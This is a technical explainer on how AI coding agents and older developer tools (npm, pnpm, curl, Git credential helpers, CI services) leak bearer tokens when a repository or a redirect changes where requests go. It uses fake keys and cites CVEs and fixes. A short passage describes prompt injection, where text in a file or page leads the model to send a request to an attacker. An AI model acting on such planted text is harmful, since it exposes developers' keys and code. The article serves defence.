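# How AI coding agents expose API keys when they send authenticated network requests

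## What an authenticated request is and how it can go to the wrong server

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that gives a language model access to a developer's files and command line, so the model can read and edit a software project and run commands in it. The model usually runs on the AI company's servers. The agent sends text to the model over the internet and carries out the steps the model returns.

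An AI coding agent attaches a secret, usually an API key, to nearly every message it sends to the company that runs its model, so that the company knows whom to bill. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Developers often run agents on projects that other people wrote, and these projects can contain settings files that the agent reads when it starts. If one of these files changes the address the agent sends its messages to, the key goes to the new address too. The key can leak this way without anyone breaking into the developer's computer.

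### The request and the key

Here is a schematic request, with a fake key and a host name that exists only for examples:

```
POST /v1/responses HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer FAKE-KEY-1234
Content-Type: application/json

{"model": "example-model", "input": "Why does the login test fail?"}
```

An authenticated request is a network request that carries a secret proving who sent it. In this one, the secret is the key on the `Authorization` line. The path on the first line and the `Host` line give the destination. The lines from `Host` to `Content-Type` are headers, which carry information about the message, and the last line is the body. A coding agent's request body often includes pages of the project's source code, so a request sent to the wrong server can expose that code as well as the key.

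OpenAI's *API Overview* and Anthropic's *API overview* both prescribe this header, and Anthropic's also lists an older one, `x-api-key`, that still works. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that the developer generates the key once and the client sends it with every request. Since an agent calls the model again after almost every step, it may send the same key hundreds of times in an afternoon, and a single request to the wrong address is enough to expose it.

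Programmers rarely write out the full URL for each request. The client stores the server's address once, in a setting called the base URL, and appends a path for each operation. If the base URL changes from `https://api.example.com` to `https://elsewhere.example`, the client builds the same request, with the same `Authorization` line, and sends it to the new server.

Vendors make the address a setting because some customers couldn't use the tool with a fixed one. Many companies want their staff's requests to pass through a gateway, which Anthropic describes as a proxy that an organization runs between Claude Code and the model provider. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists other uses, including a separate address for customers whose data must stay in a particular region and models that run on the developer's own machine.

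### Why the wrong server can use the key

*RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines them as secrets that work the same way for anyone who has them. The server checks that the token is valid but not who is presenting it. Most API keys behave like this, whichever header carries them.

A bearer token is itself the secret, so the client has to send the secret to use it. In proof-of-possession schemes, the client instead keeps a cryptographic key to itself and sends only a signature made with that key, which the server cannot use to produce new signatures. If a bearer token goes to the wrong server, the server's operator can read it from the header and send requests to the real provider, which will bill them to the developer. How much this costs depends on the limits on the key. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through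 one API, recommends a credit limit on every key, because a leaked key without one can be used to spend the whole balance, including automatic top-ups.

Jones and Hardt treat disclosure to unintended parties as the main danger of bearer tokens. They recommend that the issuer write the intended audience into each token, so that a thief cannot use it at another service. This does little to protect a model provider's key, because the thief wants to use it at that provider. Their advice to keep a token's life to an hour or less helps more, since it limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. Anthropic offers short-lived tokens, but its *Authentication* page suggests them for production systems and automated pipelines, and ordinary API keys for local development, where many coding agents run.

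HTTPS encrypts the connection and checks the server's identity, but it doesn't stop a client from sending a key to the wrong server if the URL names that server. The client takes the host name from the URL and verifies that the server's certificate, a signed statement of the names it may answer for, covers that name. According to RFC 9110, the current HTTP standard, this check is meant to prevent impersonation by an attacker who is on the network path or who controls the lookup that turns host names into network addresses. An attacker who can write the URL doesn't need to impersonate anyone. They can use their own domain with a valid certificate, so the check passes and the client sends the key over an encrypted connection to the attacker's server, which can read it.

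*RFC 2818* (Rescorla, 2000), an early HTTPS specification that has since been replaced, warns that the URL often comes from an untrusted source and that the certificate check "provides no protection against attacks where this source is compromised". Its example is a link on a web page that arrived without encryption. It advises users to examine the certificate carefully, which was a lot to ask of people using browsers in 2000 and makes no sense for an agent that sends requests in the background.

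### Who can change the address

Agents, like most developer tools, read their settings from several ranked places, called configuration layers. One layer consists of environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes to any program it starts. The table lists the main layers for the two agents.

| Layer | Claude Code | Codex | Who can write it |
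|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | `--settings` | `--config` | Whoever starts the agent |
| Environment variables | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` | `OPENAI_API_KEY` | Whoever sets up the machine or the terminal |
| User-level configuration (in the home directory) | `~/.claude/settings.json` | `~/.codex/config.toml` | The developer |
| Repository-controlled files (in the project) | `.claude/settings.json` | `.codex/config.toml` | Anyone who can change the project |

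The last row is the one an outsider can write. A repository is a project's folder together with its history, usually under the version-control program Git. Cloning a repository downloads a copy of it, including any settings files. The author of those files may be the owner of an open-source project whom the developer has never met, or a contributor whose proposed change the developer has downloaded to review.

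A file in the project folder may belong to the developer rather than an outsider. For example, Claude Code also reads `.claude/settings.local.json`, which holds one developer's private settings for one project and is normally ignored by Git. Claude Code applies the permissions in that file without further steps as long as Git doesn't track it. If Git does track it, the file may have come from someone else, so Claude Code treats it like the shared settings file.

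In Claude Code, the shared project file takes precedence over the developer's own user-level file, and OpenAI's *Config basics* gives the same order for Codex. This order makes sense for most settings, because a team wants everyone on a project to use the same ones. But it also lets an outsider who can write to the project file override the base URL the developer chose.

An outsider can sometimes set environment variables too. A Claude Code settings file can set them in its `env` block, and Anthropic notes that these values override any the developer's terminal has already set. Claude Code now holds back most `env` values from a shared project file until the developer has answered a trust prompt, the question a tool asks before it applies the settings of a newly opened folder. Codex now ignores the project's configuration until the developer trusts the project, and even then it discards settings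 that could redirect credentials, such as `openai_base_url`.

### The condition that the leaks share

A credential can leak when whoever chooses the request's destination deserves less trust than the credential's owner. An administrator who points every employee's agent at the company gateway doesn't create this risk, because the company owns the key. Neither does a developer who sets a base URL in the terminal for their own key. The risk does arise with a stranger's project on a developer's laptop, or a stranger's proposed change on a continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests code automatically and often has the organization's secrets in its environment. npm, the package manager for JavaScript, leaked its users' tokens this way in 2016, before coding agents existed.

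A project can bring the condition about by several routes:

- A settings file names the server, so that the base URL leads to a stranger's machine, as in the Claude Code flaw CVE-2026-21852.
- A settings file names a proxy, an intermediary that handles the client's traffic on its way to the right server.
- A settings file puts a marker such as `${NAME}` in a URL or a header, and the client replaces it with the value of that environment variable, a step known as placeholder expansion.
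- A server that the client contacts answers with a redirect, an instruction to repeat the request at another address, and the client repeats it with the key still attached.
- Text that the agent reads persuades the model to write the request itself.

These routes are not equally easy. A proxy setting exposes less than a base URL does, because an ordinary proxy only relays HTTPS traffic and cannot read it. The key leaks if the request uses plain HTTP, or if some other setting makes the client accept the proxy's own certificate. (A company gateway is a proxy in a looser sense. The base URL names it, so the encrypted connection ends there and the gateway can read everything.)

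With placeholder expansion, the author of the file needs to know only the name of the variable that holds the secret, and vendors print the usual names in their documentation. The feature also has harmless uses, such as npm's example of a folder path that begins with `${HOME}`, the developer's home directory. Codex can reach a similar result without a placeholder, because an entry for a model provider contains both `base_url`, the server, and `env_key`, the name of the variable that holds the key. Whoever writes the entry chooses both, but this is one of the entries that Codex discards from a project's file.

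Some HTTP clients drop the `Authorization` header when a redirect leads to a different host. In a GitHub comment, Paul Millar lists three: the Python library Requests, the Go language's standard client, and the command-line program curl, which made the change in version 7.58.0 after a report of a low-severity vulnerability. The current HTTP standard recommends that a client remove an `Authorization` header that it generated automatically, but recommends only that it consider removing headers that the calling program added. A key in a header with a less familiar name, such as `x-api-key`, is safe on a redirect only if the client is programmed to remove that header too.

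When the model writes the request, the destination doesn't come from a setting, so preventing a project from changing certain settings is no defence. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a file or web page that the model follows as if they came from the developer. By default, Codex takes web search results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of from live pages. This reduces the exposure, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

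### How this differs from publishing a key by mistake

The better-known way to expose an API key is to commit it to a repository's history and then make the repository public. Anthropic warns against putting a credential in Claude Code's shared project file because everyone who clones the repository would receive it. GitHub's secret scanning searches repositories for strings that look like keys. OpenRouter is a partner in that program and emails users whose keys it believes others have obtained.

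A scanner that looks for exposed keys won't detect a redirected request, because the hostile repository contains no key, only an address or the name of a variable. The key's owner hasn't published it either, and may have followed the usual advice. OpenAI tells developers to load keys from an environment variable or a key management service, which protects well against committing a key by accident. This advice doesn't protect against a malicious base URL, because the client still loads the key and sends it to whatever address the setting specifies.

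Revoking the key fixes the problem in both cases, and at OpenAI it takes effect within a few seconds. But the owner first has to know that the key was exposed. The wrong server can forward each request to the real provider and return the answer, as a legitimate gateway does. The agent then works normally, and the first sign of trouble may be an unfamiliar charge on the bill.

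## 2014 to 2022: npm's bearer-token leak and the rule that a token belongs to one host

npm is the command-line program with which JavaScript developers download other people's code, in units called packages, and publish their own. It fetches packages from a registry, a server that stores them. The public registry at `registry.npmjs.org` is the default, and many companies run private ones. Anyone can download a public package, but publishing requires a login, so npm keeps a token for each developer who has logged in.

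From late 2014, npm's public registry used HTTP bearer tokens to authenticate users. According to Norvell's *npm security updates v2.15.1 and v3.8.3*, a design flaw made npm send a logged-in user's token with every request, regardless of the destination server. Anyone who could get npm to contact their web server could collect tokens.

Exploiting the flaw wasn't difficult. Ecosyste.ms' *npm Token Leak in npm* mentions install scripts, which are commands that a package runs on the developer's machine while npm installs it. A hostile install script can usually read the token from the developer's disk anyway, so the flaw probably mattered more where no hostile code ran, such as when a project lists a package by its web address instead of its name and npm downloads it from that address.

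With a stolen token, the attacker could do anything on the registry that the developer could, including publishing new versions of the developer's packages. Other people's projects might then download those versions, so one leaked token could put hostile code on machines that had never contacted the attacker's server.

The npm team fixed the flaw, CVE-2016-3956 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, in March 2016 with versions 2.15.1 and 3.8.3. From then on, npm sent the token only to the registry or registries in use for the current install. Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, ships with a copy of npm, so its users needed the fix too. *CVE-2016-3956*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists four affected Node.js release lines. Norvell later added that three of the repaired Node.js releases contained npm 2.15.1 mislabeled as 2.15.0.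 A developer who checked the version number would have concluded that the flaw was still there.

The team accepted that the fix might break some users' setups. In npm's *fixing a bearer token vulnerability*, it answered "Will this break my current setup?" with "Maybe." It didn't expect trouble, but too many kinds of registry software were in use for it to be sure. For instance, a private registry that kept its package files on a second server, and expected the same token there, could have stopped working. The team asked users to report anything that broke. It also told anyone who suspected a leak to invalidate their tokens and log in again, and warned that this could stop CI builds until someone replaced the stored token.

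### Storing the host with the token

The 2016 fix left open who decides which registry npm uses. A project can contain its own `.npmrc`, npm's settings file, whose settings override those in the developer's user-level `~/.npmrc`. If the developer's file holds a token with no host attached and the project's file names a stranger's registry, npm uses the stranger's registry.

Host binding removes the ambiguity. It is the rule that a client stores a credential together with the host it belongs to and sends it nowhere else. npm requires it for every credential in an `.npmrc` file, which must begin with a prefix that names the registry:

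```
; no longer accepted
_authToken=FAKE-TOKEN-5678

; accepted
//registry.npmjs.org/:_authToken=FAKE-TOKEN-5678
```

npm calls the second form scoped. The prefix can also include a path, so a company that hosts two teams' packages on one server can give each team a token that works only for its own part of the server. In the documentation for npm 8, npm applied the rule to passwords and tokens. The current documentation adds the settings for client certificates, which a client can use instead of a token to prove who it is.

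Suppose that a developer has the scoped token above in `~/.npmrc` and clones a project whose own `.npmrc` contains one line:

```
registry=https://packages.example/
```

The developer runs `npm install`. npm reads both files, and the project's registry setting takes precedence, so npm prepares a request to `packages.example`. It then looks for a credential whose prefix matches that address. Its only credential is for `registry.npmjs.org`, so it sends the request without an `Authorization` header. The stranger can see which packages the project requests and can send back any code, but doesn't receive the token.

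The project's author can't get around this by adding a line with the new host's prefix, because they don't know the token. The exception is when the client fills in the token from an environment variable, as in pnpm's placeholder flaws of 2026.

### When npm stopped accepting unscoped tokens

npm took until October 2022 to make the rule compulsory. In version 6 an unscoped credential still worked. Version 8 also accepted one but printed a warning, according to an issue in the tracker of Jenkins, a program that runs automated builds. On 25 August 2022 nlf (2022), in *chore(docs): add npmrc docs about scoping auth related config*, added the rule to npm's documentation. A list of the changes planned for version 9, published on GitHub, called unscoped credentials "confusing and dangerous".

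Version 9.0.0 came out on 19 October 2022, and since then npm has stopped with an error if it finds credentials in its settings that aren't tied to a host. GitHub's *npm v9.0.0 released* (2022) set out a gradual release, in which version 9 would become the default download on 9 November and be proposed for inclusion in Node.js in December and January. The release also added `npm config fix`, which repairs old settings files. Some tools had to change too, such as the Jenkins plugin for Node.js, which generated settings files in the old form.

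npm banned unscoped tokens more than six years after it fixed the leak. A leak in pnpm, another package manager that reads `.npmrc` files, suggests that the ban was worthwhile. Until 2026, pnpm accepted an unscoped token from the developer's own file and sent it to whatever registry the project's file specified. Corgea's *pnpm binds unscoped user-level npm auth credentials to a repository-selected registry*, a copy of the security advisory, describes a test by Junyi Liu with fake tokens and servers on one machine. Three versions of pnpm sent the token to the wrong registry, even with install scripts turned off. npm 10.9.7 refused the same settings and sent no token. pnpm sent scoped tokens only to their own registry, so the leak happened because the unscoped token didn't specify a host.

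pnpm had merged the settings from all the files and treated an unscoped token as the token for the default registry. A project could change the default registry, and the token went with it. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.4*, describes a gentler repair than npm's. When pnpm loads a file with an unscoped token, it now attaches the token to the registry named in that same file, or to the public registry if the file names none. A project's file can no longer move it. pnpm also prints a warning, and Kochan, its lead maintainer, plans to drop support for unscoped tokens later.

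The fix doesn't change one kind of unscoped setting, the list of certificate authorities that pnpm should trust. The list isn't secret, and companies whose proxies inspect encrypted traffic need it to apply to every host.

`ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` resembles an unscoped token because it holds a key but no host. An agent that lets a project change the base URL repeats pnpm's mistake.

### When the right server redirects the request

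Host binding controls where the client first sends a token, but the server that receives the request can answer with a redirect. Often the reason is innocent, as when a registry stores large files with a separate storage company. But if the client copies every header into the second request, the storage company gets the token too. An attacker who can make a trusted server issue a redirect can collect tokens the same way, even with no other control over the server.

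curl, a command-line program whose underlying library many other programs use, had this flaw for most of its history. curl's *HTTP authentication leak in redirects* (2018) traces it to the first commit in the project's records. If a user supplied an `Authorization` header by hand, as people often do with bearer tokens, curl sent it to the first host and then to any host it was redirected to. Craig de Stigter reported the problem on 18 January 2018, and the project released a fix six days later.

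curl now sends such a header only to the original host unless the user adds the option `--location-trusted`. The project said openly that this changed behaviour for people who had relied on forwarding.

The Python library Requests fixed a similar leak in 2014 (CVE-2014-1829), in which a server could read a password from the user's `.netrc` file that Requests had sent with a redirected request. A narrower flaw remained until version 2.20.0 in 2018. If a server redirected a request from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP on the same host, Requests kept the `Authorization` header. The token went to the right server, but anyone watching the network could read it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2018-18074*.

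Severity ratings are a poor guide to these cases. curl's developers rated their flaw "low", although it could send a token directly to a third party. *CVE-2018-18074* (2018), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the Requests flaw at 7.5 out of 10, or "high", although an attacker must be able to watch the traffic.

npm's own handling of redirects improved in 2017, more than a year after the fix for the token leak. Socket's *make-fetch-happen* records the change in the HTTP library of that name, which npm uses: since version 2.4.3, a redirect to a different host has removed the authorization.

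A client can leak a token even when it implements the rule. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-45336* (2025) describes a flaw in Go's standard HTTP client. If `a.com` redirected a request to `b.com`, Go correctly removed the `Authorization` header. If `b.com` then redirected the request to another page on `b.com`, Go put the header back, because that redirect stayed within one domain. A client has to check each new address against the one for which the user supplied the token, not just against the previous address.

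RFC 9110 leaves the client some discretion over headers that the calling program added. The Fetch Standard, which defines how browsers make requests for web pages, is stricter and requires the browser to remove `Authorization` when a redirect leads to a different origin, meaning one with a different scheme (`https` or `http`), host or port. In *Intent to Ship*, Ishibashi (2023) proposed adopting this rule in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, and reported that all browser vendors had agreed to it.

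Programs outside the browser use the same `fetch` function, and the rule broke some of them. Babcock's program stopped working after Node.js adopted the rule, and he objected that `fetch` has no equivalent of curl's `--location-trusted`. He could find no documented way to call a service that requires an API key and also redirects its callers.

The rule also doesn't cover every header that can contain a key. In a 2022 discussion on the bug tracker of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, Youenn Fablet wrote that application-specific headers such as `X-API-Key` should probably be part of the redirected request. A browser has no general way of knowing that such a header contains a secret.

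### Comparing hosts and comparing origins

Some clients that remove the header after a redirect decide whether the destination has changed by comparing only the host name, while others compare origins. The table shows how the results differ for a request that begins at `https://registry.example/pkg`.

| Redirect leads to | Same host? | Same origin? | Who could newly read a forwarded token |
|---|---|---|---|
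| `https://registry.example/files/pkg` | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| `http://registry.example/pkg` | Yes | No | Anyone watching the network |
| `https://registry.example:8443/pkg` | Yes | No | Possibly another service on the same host |
| `https://files.example/pkg` | No | No | The operator of the other host |

A contributor to a curl mailing list argued for comparing hosts before resending a token on a redirect. The same name normally leads to the same server, and a malicious server would already have the token from the first request. That argument holds for the server's operator, but not for someone watching the network. They can't read the traffic while the connection is encrypted, but they can after a redirect to plain HTTP.

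npm's prefixes don't settle the question either. They begin with `//` and so name no scheme, which means that a token scoped to `//registry.example/` isn't tied to HTTPS by its prefix.

In a program's documentation, "host" may also cover the protocol and port. When a user asked in 2025 whether curl removes credentials if only the port or the protocol changes, Stenberg (2025), in *Redirections and port / http-https change*, replied that "host" in this context includes both. The documentation for Deno, another program for running JavaScript, had said that Deno had no concept of origins. But in the advisory for a redirect leak, which Miggo's *CVE-2025-21620* reproduces, Deno's developers also counted a change of protocol or port as a reason to drop the header.

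A strict origin comparison can break logins on the many sites that redirect visitors from HTTP to HTTPS on the same host, because it treats the redirect as a move to a different origin. After curl tightened its rule, a user's Git logins failed on such a redirect, and a Git developer explained on a curl mailing list that curl was now discarding the credentials during the redirect.

Soph's 2026 code change, *Address review*, avoids the problem by keeping the credential when a redirect goes from HTTP to HTTPS on the same host and dropping it when the redirect goes from HTTPS to HTTP. Soph wrote that requiring an exact match would have withheld credentials from working setups, and GitHub itself redirects from HTTP to HTTPS.

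Ports cause a smaller problem. HTTPS uses port 443 unless the address gives another, so `https://registry.example` and `https://registry.example:443` are the same origin written in two ways. In a 2023 code review on GitHub, pnpm's developers dealt with private packages that failed to install because their addresses included `:443`. A 2026 patch for the Yocto Project, which maintains tools for building Linux systems, avoids this by filling in the default port before comparing scheme, host and port.

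### pnpm's decision in 2026

pnpm's maintainers had to decide in 2026 whether comparing hosts was enough. They had received a private report with two findings. They accepted the first, a placeholder flaw in proxy settings, and published an advisory, which Inedo's *PGV-2664638* (2026) reproduces. The second finding was that pnpm keeps the `Authorization` header when a registry redirects it from HTTPS to HTTP on the same host. This is what Requests had fixed as a vulnerability in 2018, but the pnpm maintainers declined to treat it as one.

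Their first reason was that npm, Yarn (a third JavaScript package manager) and reqwest (a Rust HTTP library) also compare hosts. Their second was that a registry that redirects users from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP "is itself the broken component". They moved the question to a public discussion.

The second reason is stronger. An attacker on the network can't forge the redirect, because the first connection is encrypted. The leak can begin only if the registry sends its own users to an insecure address, and the registry's operator should fix that. The first reason shows that pnpm's behavior is common, but some other clients behave differently. Nemec's change in *drupal_http_request() fails to strip Cookie or Authorization headers on HTTP downgrade* makes Drupal, a program for running websites, drop both `Authorization` and cookies when a redirect leads to plain HTTP.

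The developers of ws, a JavaScript WebSocket library, agreed with pnpm that the server is at fault but still protected the user. Their 2022 commit *Drop sensitive headers when following insecure redirects* says that "handling this condition is not hard" and reduces the risk. This seems the stronger position, because the person whose token leaks usually controls neither the registry nor the client, and the client can prevent the leak with a short check. If the registry then rejects the request for lack of a token, the install fails and someone finds out about the bad redirect.

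The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, may soon recommend the same as best current practice. *Protecting Credentials with HTTP APIs* (Salz, Bishop and Kleidl, 2026) states that clients must not send any header containing a secret token over an insecure channel, with no exception for a redirect on the same host. By June 2026 the document had reached the editing queue that precedes publication.

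Salz and colleagues focus mainly on redirects from HTTP to HTTPS. Such a redirect comes too late, because the client has already sent the token unencrypted. The request then succeeds, so the developer has no reason to notice that the configured address was wrong. They cite a May 2024 check that found more than two dozen websites with such problems. They want servers to refuse any unencrypted request that carries a credential and to revoke the credential immediately.

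They recommend that clients use only HTTPS unless the user or the calling program explicitly specifies that an insecure connection is expected. That permission should be separate from the address, so an `http://` address in a project's settings file would not be enough to make a client send its token unencrypted.

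## 2020 to 2025: Tokens leaked by Git credential helpers and CI systems

npm keeps its own tokens and decides for itself where to send them. Git usually splits this work between two programs. Git makes the request, and a separate program, called a credential helper, stores the password. The helper never sees the request. It knows only the host name that Git passes to it, so the password reaches the right server only if both programs read that name in the same way.

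The password that Git sends is often a bearer token, such as the personal access tokens that users generate in their account settings on GitHub and many similar sites. Depending on the token's permissions, a thief can use it to read or change private projects.

### How Git gets a password from a credential helper

Suppose that a developer clones `https://example.com/foo.git` and the server requires a login. According to the manual for Git, the exchange then goes like this:

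1. Git splits the address into parts and writes them as a short text, with one part on each line and a blank line at the end.
2. Git starts the helper and passes it the text.
3. The helper searches its storage, such as the macOS keychain, for a password saved for that protocol and host. It returns the username and password in the same format.
4. Git sends them to the server.
5. If the server accepts the password, Git tells the helper to keep it. If the server rejects it, Git tells the helper to erase it.

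With a fake token, the two messages look like this:

```
# from Git to the helper
protocol=https
host=example.com

# from the helper to Git
username=dev
password=FAKE-TOKEN-9012
```

If no helper has a matching password, Git asks the user for one in the terminal. By default, Git leaves the repository path out of its request to the helper, so it also uses a token saved for one project on a host for every other project there.

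Git compares host names in its credential settings exactly, so a setting for `example.com` doesn't apply to `foo.example.com`, and it treats `http` and `https` as different. This binds credentials to hosts only if the credential helper also returns the right password. The manual page on Git credentials advises helpers to fill in only the username and password. If a helper returns the password for another host, Git sends it without checking.

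The message format is also fragile. A newline always ends a value, and there is no way to write a newline inside one.

### The newline flaw of 2020

A web address can't contain a newline directly, but it can contain a code that stands for one. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, discovered that Git decoded this code and copied the newline into its message to the credential helper. The helper treated whatever followed the newline as a separate line, which an attacker could use to name a second host. The helper then looked up the password for the second host, and Git sent that password to the server it was connecting to.

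This flaw, CVE-2020-5260, gave an attacker more choice than npm's leak of 2016. That leak exposed one kind of token. Here the two hosts didn't have to be related, as peff (2020), in *malicious URLs may cause Git to present stored credentials to the wrong server*, explains, so the attacker could ask for the stored password of any host and have it sent to any other. (peff is the user name of Jeff King, the GitHub engineer who wrote the fix.)

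A crafted address of this kind looks odd, and few developers would paste one into a terminal. King thought an attack was more likely to go through a system that clones addresses the user never sees. Git itself can do this when a project includes other repositories, called submodules, and lists their addresses in a file named `.gitmodules`. If the developer asks Git to fetch the submodules too, Git contacts every address on the list. The file comes with the repository, so the repository's author, who may be a stranger, chooses those addresses.

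On 14 April 2020, the Git project released fixed versions for ten release lines, from 2.17.4 to 2.26.1. Git now refuses to pass a credential helper any value that contains a newline. For people who couldn't upgrade, the most complete workaround was to turn off credential helpers.

### Clone2Leak

The 2020 fix blocked newlines as Git defines them, but some helpers used a broader definition. In October 2024, RyotaK, a security engineer at GMO Flatt Security, was working on GitHub's bug bounty when he began reading the source code of GitHub Desktop, a graphical program for using Git. He found that a malicious project could obtain the user's credentials, then looked for similar flaws in other Git tools. *Clone2Leak* (RyotaK, 2025) describes what he found.

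| Program | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Desktop (CVE-2025-23040) | Treated a carriage return as the end of a line | 3.4.12 |
| Git Credential Manager (CVE-2024-50338) | Treated a carriage return as the end of a line | 2.6.1 |
| Git (CVE-2024-52006) | Passed carriage returns to helpers | 2.48.1 and eight older release lines |
| Git LFS (CVE-2024-53263) | Passed on newlines from a file in the project | 3.6.1 |
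| GitHub CLI (CVE-2024-53858) | Offered GitHub tokens to unrelated hosts | 2.63.0 |
| GitHub Codespaces | Returned the token whatever the host | Changed by GitHub on its own servers |

A carriage return is a control character that some systems use to end a line. It has no special meaning in Git's format, but GitHub Desktop read Git's messages with a JavaScript feature that treats it as a line break. Git Credential Manager, a helper that comes with Git for Windows, did the same through a standard component of Microsoft's .NET platform. An attacker could therefore repeat the 2020 attack by using a carriage return instead. In GitHub Desktop, the exposed secrets could include the user's GitHub token and credentials for other hosts, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23040* (2025).

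The helpers were at fault under the rules of the format, but the Git project also treated the problem as a vulnerability in Git. Some widely used programming platforms read a carriage return as a newline, which left the 2020 protection incomplete (INCIBE, *CVE-2024-52006*, 2025). Git now refuses to send a helper any value that contains a carriage return, unless the user turns the check off. Fixing Git was the better choice because the Git project can't correct every helper that people have written, and a real host name has no use for a carriage return.

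The Git project released the change on 14 January 2025 together with a fix for a related flaw. *git: 2 vulnerabilities fixed* (2025), a notice sent to a security mailing list, summarizes that flaw. When Git had no stored password and asked the user for one, it printed the address without sanitizing it, so a submodule's address could make the prompt appear to name a trusted site while the password went elsewhere. Here the user, rather than a credential helper, supplied the password and was misled by the same kind of message.

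Git LFS, an extension for storing large files, had a flaw that more closely resembles what later happened with coding agents. It communicates with credential helpers directly and reads its server address from `.lfsconfig`, a file in the project. Git checks addresses for newlines but doesn't read that file, so addresses in it went unchecked. Git LFS now rejects newlines and carriage returns in the messages it sends to the helper. Tenable's *CVE-2024-53263* lists no workaround for people who can't upgrade.

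#### Helpers that didn't check the host

The last two flaws in the table needed no special characters. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, can act as Git's credential helper. GitHub also sells GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of its site that companies run on their own machines under their own host names. `gh` treated any host it didn't recognize as one of these servers and supplied a token for it from an environment variable. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-53858* lists the affected commands, including `gh repo clone` and `gh pr checkout`, which downloads a proposed change for review. If the project had a submodule on another host, that host could receive the token.

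Two of the variables mattered only to users of GitHub's enterprise product. The third, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, mattered only if another variable indicated that `gh` was running in GitHub Codespaces, a service that gives developers ready-made cloud machines. Codespaces always sets that variable. Version 2.63.0 limits the hosts for which `gh` supplies tokens and uses `GITHUB_TOKEN` only for GitHub's own sites. Users also had to revoke their tokens, since upgrading doesn't protect a token that has already leaked.

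The credential helper built into Codespaces was a short script that returned `GITHUB_TOKEN` no matter which host Git asked about. GitHub first configured Git to call the script only for GitHub's own site. Later it also made the script return nothing if the requested address wasn't GitHub's.

RyotaK recommends that people who write their own credential helper make it check the host before returning a password, because the Git project's documentation has included an example that returns a fixed password to every host. Alternatively, they can attach the helper to one host in Git's settings, so that Git never calls it for any other.

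Like npm's unscoped tokens, these variables don't specify a host, so `gh` needed its own rule for which hosts could receive each token, and that rule was too broad. A credential helper should return nothing for a host it doesn't recognize, although an enterprise user may then have to specify their server once.

GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* advised people who couldn't upgrade at once not to fetch submodules from untrusted projects, and to avoid the credential helper by cloning only public projects. A developer can follow this advice by hand, but someone would have to change the settings of a CI service that clones and builds whatever it receives.

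### Why CI jobs expose secrets

When someone changes a project's code, a CI service runs jobs on a temporary machine called a runner. After the tests pass, many projects also use the service to upload a package to a registry, install the new version on company servers or update the version number in the repository. Each of these steps needs a credential. Projects commonly store the credentials with the CI service, which puts them in environment variables when a job starts. Any program that runs in the job can then read them.

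CI jobs also run a lot of code that the project's owners didn't write. They download libraries and build tools, often in whatever version is current that day. They also run code from pull requests. An outsider can copy a public project (called making a fork), change the copy and propose the change to the original project as a pull request. The CI service usually builds the proposed version to check whether it passes the tests, and the build runs project scripts that the outsider may have edited.

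Host binding gives little protection in CI, because hostile code in a job can read the token from the environment and send it anywhere as ordinary data. Unlike a laptop, CI can also leak a token through the log of a job's output, which strangers can usually read on a public project.

### Codecov's altered script

Codecov's service measures how much of a program's code its tests run. In 2021, customers uploaded their results with a script called the Bash Uploader, which many CI jobs downloaded from Codecov on every run and executed immediately.

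An attacker found a storage key inside a Docker image, a packaged copy of software, that Codecov had published for customers who host the service themselves. The build process had left the key in an intermediate layer of the image, and the key let the attacker edit the script in Codecov's cloud storage. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) dates the first change to 31 January 2021 and the last day of exposure to 1 April. The altered script was in place intermittently, for 108 separate periods by Codecov's count.

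The attacker added a single line of code that sent every environment variable in the job, along with the address of the project's repository, to a server outside Codecov's network. It sent the stolen tokens in the body of a new request, rather than through a setting that redirected a legitimate one.

A customer discovered that the script had been altered by computing its checksum, a short value derived from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The result didn't match the checksum Codecov had published on GitHub, because the attacker had changed the script that customers downloaded but not the published checksum. Codecov acknowledges in its *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) that it hadn't properly documented how to do this check, which may be why two months passed before anyone reported a mismatch.

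Codecov removed the change the day it learned of it but did not tell customers until two weeks later, on 15 April. It said it needed the time to investigate. Until then, customers unaware of the theft had no reason to replace their stolen keys, so the attacker could keep using them. The company later sent customers the names of the variables that might have leaked, revoked the storage key and replaced the script with a signed program.

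### Travis CI and builds of forks

Travis CI, another CI service, had a rule to withhold a project's secrets when it built a pull request from a fork. Its documentation, as quoted by The Register (2021), warned that an outsider could otherwise manipulate a pull request to expose environment variables, and that the project's maintainer "would have no protection against this attack".

On 9 September 2021, conda-forge, a volunteer project that builds scientific software packages, noticed that packages from unapproved pull requests were appearing in its public channel. Travis CI's protection for secrets had failed, and builds of outsiders' forks had received the upload tokens. *Travis CI Security Incident* (Becker, 2021) reports that the project's logs showed this happening since about 3 September. conda-forge immediately shut off all its Travis CI builds, replaced its tokens and marked the packages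 from pull requests as broken. About 70 of its package repositories had exposed their tokens. The token for its main channel wasn't among them, and the project knew of no attack.

Travis CI, by contrast, said in its bulletin that a series of patches beginning on 3 September had resolved the issue, and that it had found no evidence of misuse. NVD's *CVE-2021-41077*, the official record of the flaw, lists builds from 3 to 10 September as exposed. Conda-forge's dates are more credible because they match that record and conda-forge had the packages as evidence, and they mean that the leak began on the day Travis CI said its patches began.

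The bulletin also stressed that the secrets remained encrypted in Travis CI's database. That encryption did not prevent the leak, because the service has to decrypt a secret before a build can use it, and outsiders' code ran in builds where the secrets were present. The official record describes an attacker who forks a public project and prints files during the build, which would expose the secrets in the build log. The conda-forge case was different because the builds used the tokens for their normal purpose and uploaded packages to the right server.

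### tj-actions and the public log

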